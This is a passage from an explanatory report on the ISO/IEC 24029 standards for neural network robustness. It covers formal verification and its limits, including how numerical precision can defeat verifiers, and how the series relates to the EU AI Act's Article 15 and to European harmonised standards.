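The result for the two-input network is local, since it covers only inputs near (1, 0.5). Even if an evaluator proves the same kind of property for 1,000 photographs, a network that processes images may still fail near the next one. ISO/IEC acknowledge this drawback but say local properties are more common because they are easier to specify. Global properties are practical where each input has a meaning, such as the speed of an approaching aircraft, but it is much harder to say which combinations of pixel values count as a valid photograph.

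No useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere. The two-input network switches from A to B at *x*₂ = 0, so a tiny change to the input (1, 0.001) can always switch its label. Wang and colleagues find no agreed definition of global robustness, but they describe two ways to handle inputs near a boundary. Leino and colleagues let the classifier refuse to answer there. Katz and colleagues limit the change in the score instead of the label. Whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, their scores must differ by at most some ε.

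The two-input network satisfies the second definition with ε = 2δ, because its score never changes by more than twice the change in the input. By the reasoning behind the separability methods in the draft of Part 3, this global bound also gives local results. For the input (1, 0.5), whose score is 1, the limit is again 0.5, though here the maximum rate of change is exact rather than estimated from samples.

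### From design to operation

Part 2 applies these properties at four stages of a system's life. During design, developers can use them to find classes that the network confuses. AZSTAND describes a procedure in which the developer enlarges regions around test examples until the outputs for different classes begin to overlap. The first classes to overlap are those the network separates worst, and at this stage the developer can still change the training data or the architecture.

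Formal methods supplement statistical tests and field trials in verification and validation, without replacing them. The evaluator may divide the domain and prove properties on parts of it, but has to justify the division. Otherwise, a supplier could report proofs only for the parts where the properties are easy to prove.

The evaluator also needs a function that describes the perturbation, with at least one parameter that has a minimum and a maximum. Brightness is simple because one number shifts every pixel, and blur also has a formula. Water drops on a lens have no such formula, and Part 2 suggests illustrating them with masks laid over the image. A proof that uses five masks does not cover a drop of a different shape. Medical images raise a similar problem because organs vary in size and shape in ways that no simple formula describes.

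Once a network is in operation, operators can use the same criteria to check whether new inputs still resemble those the evaluator validated, and whether a network that keeps learning has become less robust. A formal analysis always takes more computing power than running the network once, so if a network produces ten outputs a second, the operator may be able to analyse only a few of them.

### When a proof fails on the device

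Deployment, the stage between validation and operation, can invalidate a proof. Suppose rounding the weights changes the two-input network's score to *h*₁ − 1.1*h*₂. The network still answers A at (1, 0.5), but the exact limit on *e* drops from 0.5 to about 0.43. The original proof covered the point (1.45, 0.05) at *e* = 0.45, but that point's score is now −0.04, so the network answers B.

The order of operations matters as well. Suppose a supplier adds 2*s* − 2 to the original score, where

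*s* = (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic *s* is 1, so the addition changes nothing and the proof for *e* below 0.5 still holds. But a computer using ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. Then *s* is 0, the score drops by 2, and the network answers B for every input in the square. The fault disappears if a compiler reorders the calculation to do the subtraction first.

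In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that exploit the order and precision of operations on the machine that runs them, and misled every verifier they tested. Nobody would build such a network by accident, but a dishonest supplier might. The paper distinguishes a network's output in exact arithmetic from the output that the deployed machine will produce, and a verifier can bound the former correctly while being wrong about the latter.

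Part 2 already covered much of this in 2023. According to AZSTAND, Part 2's deployment clause lists several causes of problems, including compilers and hardware that reorder operations, reduced precision and non-standard rounding. The developer must determine whether the rounding error of each basic operation has a known limit, and identify how integration might change or reorder the operations. The verifier must then account for both the rounding error and these changes. In the example, rounding can shift *s* by 1 and the score by 2, so a verifier that followed the clause would correctly find that it could no longer prove the answer A.

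A verifier that accounts for the error in a device's arithmetic is hard to find. Part 2 states that most verifiers assume exact arithmetic and that their guarantees do not extend to the computations a device performs. Where no limit on the error is known, the developer has to supply one for the verifier to use. The developer has to document the assumption behind that limit, but the clause does not provide for anyone else to check it.

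The draft of Part 3 recommends statistical tests for the same problem and refers to this clause. Running the finished device on a few hundred inputs would expose the invented fault immediately, but would probably miss a fault that only a rare input triggers. A careful buyer would therefore want both the tests and a proof that accounts for the device's arithmetic.

### Does it work on every network?

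Part 2's introduction says that formal methods can have trouble with scale but are "still applicable to all types of neural networks". The body of the standard, in AZSTAND's text, is more cautious, saying that at least one formal method can analyse the most common architectures and types of data, and that each method has its limits. Complete verifiers, which always find either a proof or a counterexample, are ineffective on highly accurate networks for complex data. Simple interval methods can process networks with millions of neurons in seconds but are often too imprecise to prove the desired property.

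Bounds become less precise as networks get deeper. If each layer doubles their excess width, ten layers multiply it by about 1,000. When the bounds are inconclusive, one remedy is to split the problem into parts. At *e* = 0.45, the straight-line bound for the two-input network is −0.1, which is inconclusive. Splitting the square along *x*₁ = *x*₂ gives a score of at least 0.1 on one side and more than 1.1 on the other, which completes the proof.

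This combination has done well in VNN-COMP, an annual competition that tests verifiers on the same networks and properties under time limits. The tool α,β-CROWN, which builds on a bounding method that Part 2 cites, won every year from 2021 to 2025. The penalty for a wrong answer is many times larger than the score for a correct one. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false claim of proof is harder to detect, and they usually discover one only if another tool finds a counterexample.

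Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are very hard to verify. AZSTAND call self-attention the hardest part. Self-attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and simple bounding methods ignore this shared dependence. For example, if *x* is between −1 and 1, *x*² is between 0 and 1, but an interval method that treats the two factors as unrelated gives −1 to 1. The method cited in Part 2 divides each layer into smaller steps and calculates bounds for every position in the text.

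The requirement is also hard to write down for language. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four acceptable synonyms, the proof must cover about 95 trillion versions, and someone must first decide that they all mean the same thing. Part 2 notes that adding or removing a word without changing the meaning is difficult to express formally. For a chatbot, the evaluator would also have to define which of the many possible replies count as the same output.

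So the claim in the introduction is true only in the weak sense that an evaluator can calculate some bounds for almost any network and may report "inconclusive", one of the three permitted results. Useful proofs are realistic for small networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as aircraft controllers, and for small changes to images in moderately sized classifiers. VNN-COMP has included transformers since 2023, but these are image classifiers far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. A buyer who reads that a supplier "applied formal methods" to a large model should ask what the supplier proved, over which region and for which version of the arithmetic.

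## What part does the series play in regulation, and is it specific enough?

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to make them robust. These systems include many that employers, schools and border authorities use. Companies that follow the 24029 series to meet this requirement so far get no special legal protection in the EU, although a Spanish regulator has already based guidance on the series.

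### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings. The *Robustness guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces the article in full.

Article 15 contains no metric, threshold or list of perturbations. Suppose a road authority uses the car classifier as a safety component in managing traffic, which could make the classifier high-risk. If its accuracy falls from 96% to 91% on blurred photographs, nothing in the article settles whether 91% is "appropriate". The article only requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

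Article 15 places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, alongside the poisoning of training data, while the draft of Part 3 treats them as a robustness issue. Article 15 also covers backup systems and feedback loops in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs. Part 1 has no clause on either topic, so even a flawless assessment under the 24029 series would address only part of Article 15.

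### How a standard gains legal effect

The EU AI Act covers every sector, and its drafters left the technical detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN-CENELEC to write standards in ten areas, one of which is robustness. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the texts. The Commission says it checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system that complies with the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

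Compliance with a harmonised standard remains voluntary, but it would greatly help a provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a system or puts it on the market. The provider of the car classifier could point to the tests in the standard. Otherwise, it has to persuade an authority that its choice of tests and its five-point drop are acceptable.

CEN-CENELEC missed its original drafting deadline of 30 April 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU laws regulate. Data Protection Report's *The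 EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish.

### Why Part 1 is not a harmonised standard

CEN approved the European edition of Part 1, CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023, on 17 December 2023. JTC 21 adopted the ISO/IEC text and kept it as a technical report. National bodies then issued it under their own numbers, as Slovenia did in May 2024.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly calls this edition an "existing harmonised standard", although the paper's main argument doesn't depend on this. As a technical report, Part 1 sets no requirements. Documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

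The foreword CEN-CENELEC added to Part 1 mentions no request from the Commission. But the foreword to its *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft on quality management written for the Act, cites the Commission's request and refers readers to an annex on the draft's relationship with EU law. The Commission expected CEN-CENELEC to publish the first harmonised standards for the Act in 2026, and planned to consider citing them in the Official Journal only after that.

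The two kinds of European document are easy to confuse. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) correctly lists Part 1 as non-harmonised, but marks several other adopted ISO/IEC documents as harmonised, including one on risk management that offers only guidance. Readers can check a standard's status in a national catalogue. The Serbian one, run by ISS (2025), shows "harmonized" beside the name of the EU law only when the Official Journal cites the standard.

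Part 2 would be a more plausible candidate because it contains requirements. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 listed its European adoption as "in process" in 2024, but Tamponi and colleagues found in November 2025 that it had still not been adopted.

### The European standard that is supposed to fill the gap

JTC 21 chose to write its own standard on trustworthiness rather than develop one jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The resulting framework is EN 18229. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists five of the Commission's ten requests for the framework to answer, including the one on robustness.

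The treatment of robustness in this framework has changed. In May 2025 DIN, the German standards institute, opened a project for Part 2, "Accuracy and robustness". Its project entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*, set out plans for general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular fields. In December 2025 AESIA still expected prEN 18229-2 (the "pr" marks a draft) to become the foundational standard for assessing robustness. By July 2026, however, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency and listed no draft on robustness.

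| Part of EN 18229 | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft |
| 2 | Transparency (formerly accuracy and robustness) | Draft |
| 3 | Human oversight | Public enquiry closed 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project opened 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | Project opened 4 August 2026 |

DIN still sells the draft of Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary now describes transparency, so a provider can easily buy the wrong document.

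DIN's entry for the new Part 5 has a title, a committee and a start date but no summary or text, so it is not yet clear whether the standard will refer to the 24029 series. If JTC 21 cited ISO/IEC's Part 2 normatively, a provider would have to follow the cited clauses to claim conformity, whereas an informative reference would only suggest further reading.

The project opened 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. ISO/IEC set a 36-month schedule for their own Part 3 and missed it. On the same schedule, the European standard would arrive in August 2029, a year after the later of the two start dates for high-risk duties. JTC 21 may well be quicker because it can draw on its earlier work on accuracy and robustness, but providers would be unwise to count on that.

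### How much of the Act do international standards cover?

The Joint Research Centre has looked at this question twice. Its *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the international standards under consideration "already partially cover" the AI Act's requirements, and that planned European standards would address many of the remaining gaps.

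The Centre's 2024 brief is more critical of ISO/IEC's general approach because international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. The brief is less critical on robustness, where ISO/IEC have begun to cover techniques for certain types of system, and harmonised standards can build on that work.

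The Centre doubts that any standard could list every technique or prescribe how to measure robustness in every system. It wants requirements on how providers choose their measures and on the conditions in which they test. Part 1's six-step workflow already covers roughly these points, with its goals, metrics and testing protocol. JTC 21 would have to turn it into requirements and tie the goals to the risks that a system poses to people.

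### Robustness of what, and to what?

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards are sufficient. They argue that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system should withstand ("robustness to what"), so an evaluator has to specify both first. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, precision matters most, because blocking a harmless video is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch thieves may accept false alarms and care more about recall, the share of thieves it detects.

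They say that what the system should withstand depends on the use case, the data and the model. They compare two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images, in which "robust" meant different things. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier with six adversarial attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack, at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies measured the change in AUROC, a score for how well a classifier separates two classes.

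This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it shows only which tests the researchers chose, not which ones the systems needed. The kidney cancer researchers also took their training and test images from different sources, so a change of hospital was relevant there too. A hospital buying either system could reasonably ask for both kinds of test.

Tamponi and colleagues criticise Part 1 as highly generic, confined to neural networks and behind a paywall. It is generic, but that is a weaker criticism given that SC 42 set out only to provide background. Part 1 also contains much of the same argument. Tamponi and colleagues reject "robust to dissimilar inputs" as too vague a goal, citing Part 1, which gives it as an example of what to avoid.

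The later parts are more specific. Part 2's rules for a stability criterion require the evaluator to state "of what" and "to what", and the draft of Part 3, dated a few weeks after *Lost in Vagueness* appeared, adds thresholds for some methods. But the evaluator still chooses the numbers, and ISO/IEC give no figure for a medical scanner or a recruitment tool, so on this point the criticism holds for the whole series.

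The series covers only neural networks, which is a gap because the Act applies equally to a credit-scoring system built from decision trees. Some of the series would transfer easily to other algorithms. An evaluator can measure a performance drop in any classifier, and AESIA already applies Part 2's idea of stability to decision trees and rule-based systems. ISO/IEC's extension of the series to them is only a preliminary work item.

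The free sample of Part 1 includes the definition and the workflow, but readers have to pay for most of the methods. The costs add up for a small company that needs several standards. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight alone. Tamponi and colleagues add that researchers who cannot read the standards use other definitions of robustness instead.

### Would more layers help?

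Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for principles, terms and minimum evidence, and adding standards for particular domains. Each domain standard would list likely perturbations, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would run a repository of tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and experience between official updates. For chest X-rays, the domain standard might list new scanners and different patient populations, and the repository might point to suitable test images from other hospitals.

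The disagreement with the Joint Research Centre is over how much a general rule can specify. Suppose a standard required every provider to test each hazard in its risk assessment at the greatest strength expected in use. The maker of the car classifier would have to test heavy fog, and the maker of X-ray software would have to test unfamiliar scanners. The rule would produce a specific test for each product, but it would also let one X-ray company accept a drop in performance of 2 percentage points and its competitor accept 10. Someone who knows the field has to decide how large a drop is acceptable for patients, which is a good argument for domain standards.

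The proposal would take a lot of expert work, though. JTC 21 has not yet produced a robustness standard, and ISO/IEC struggled to find enough experts for Part 3. Providers would also have a reason to propose repository tests that their own products pass. The repository's entries would be informative only, so following them would not by itself create a presumption of conformity. Starting with thresholds for one or two fields, such as medical imaging, seems more realistic than building every layer at once.

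### Who uses the series?

AESIA's non-binding guide, revised in December 2025, came from Spain's pilot "sandbox", in which companies and authorities tried out the Act's requirements together. It takes its definition of robustness and its six steps from Part 1, and the concepts of stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability from Part 2.

The guide applies these ideas to two illustrative systems. One ranks employees for promotion. Its provider finds no suitable formal method and combines statistical and empirical methods, much as one would expect from Part 1. The other helps police detect false crime reports. The evaluator replaces 5% of the words in each test report at random, using a general Spanish word list, and checks how the system's response changes. This test is concrete but flawed, because if "stole" becomes "bought", the text no longer describes a theft and the system may be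 right to change its answer.

AESIA also recommends what it calls a formal method for the police system. The evaluator builds a function from word frequencies that gives the correct result for every report in a control group, then compares the system's predictions with the function's. This comparison proves nothing about reports outside the sample, so Part 1 would classify it as a statistical test. If a national regulator can mislabel a method this way, small companies probably will too, which supports the complaint that the guidance leaves too much to interpretation.

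The review by Mavroyiannos and colleagues comes from GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI that runs on devices such as drones and vehicles. They collected 886 standards from five technical committees, 734 of them published and 152 in draft. Screening by title and scope left 28 published standards and 19 drafts. From the published ones, they chose Parts 1 and 2 of the 24029 series for detailed study and a project seminar.

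Their selection shows that the series is relevant to engineers who work on robustness, but they describe Part 2 as a source of testing techniques, a description that fits the draft of Part 3 better. Neither GuardAI's review nor AESIA's guide assesses a working system under the series, so neither shows whether the series helps an evaluator reach a sound verdict.

GuardAI reports applying a different standard, ISO/IEC 5259-1 on data quality, to its drone images. The team removed frames with significant motion blur before labelling the rest. This makes the data cleaner, but a drone in flight will still produce blurred frames, and Part 1 lists both blur and vibration as perturbations. A robustness assessment would need to put such frames back into the test set.
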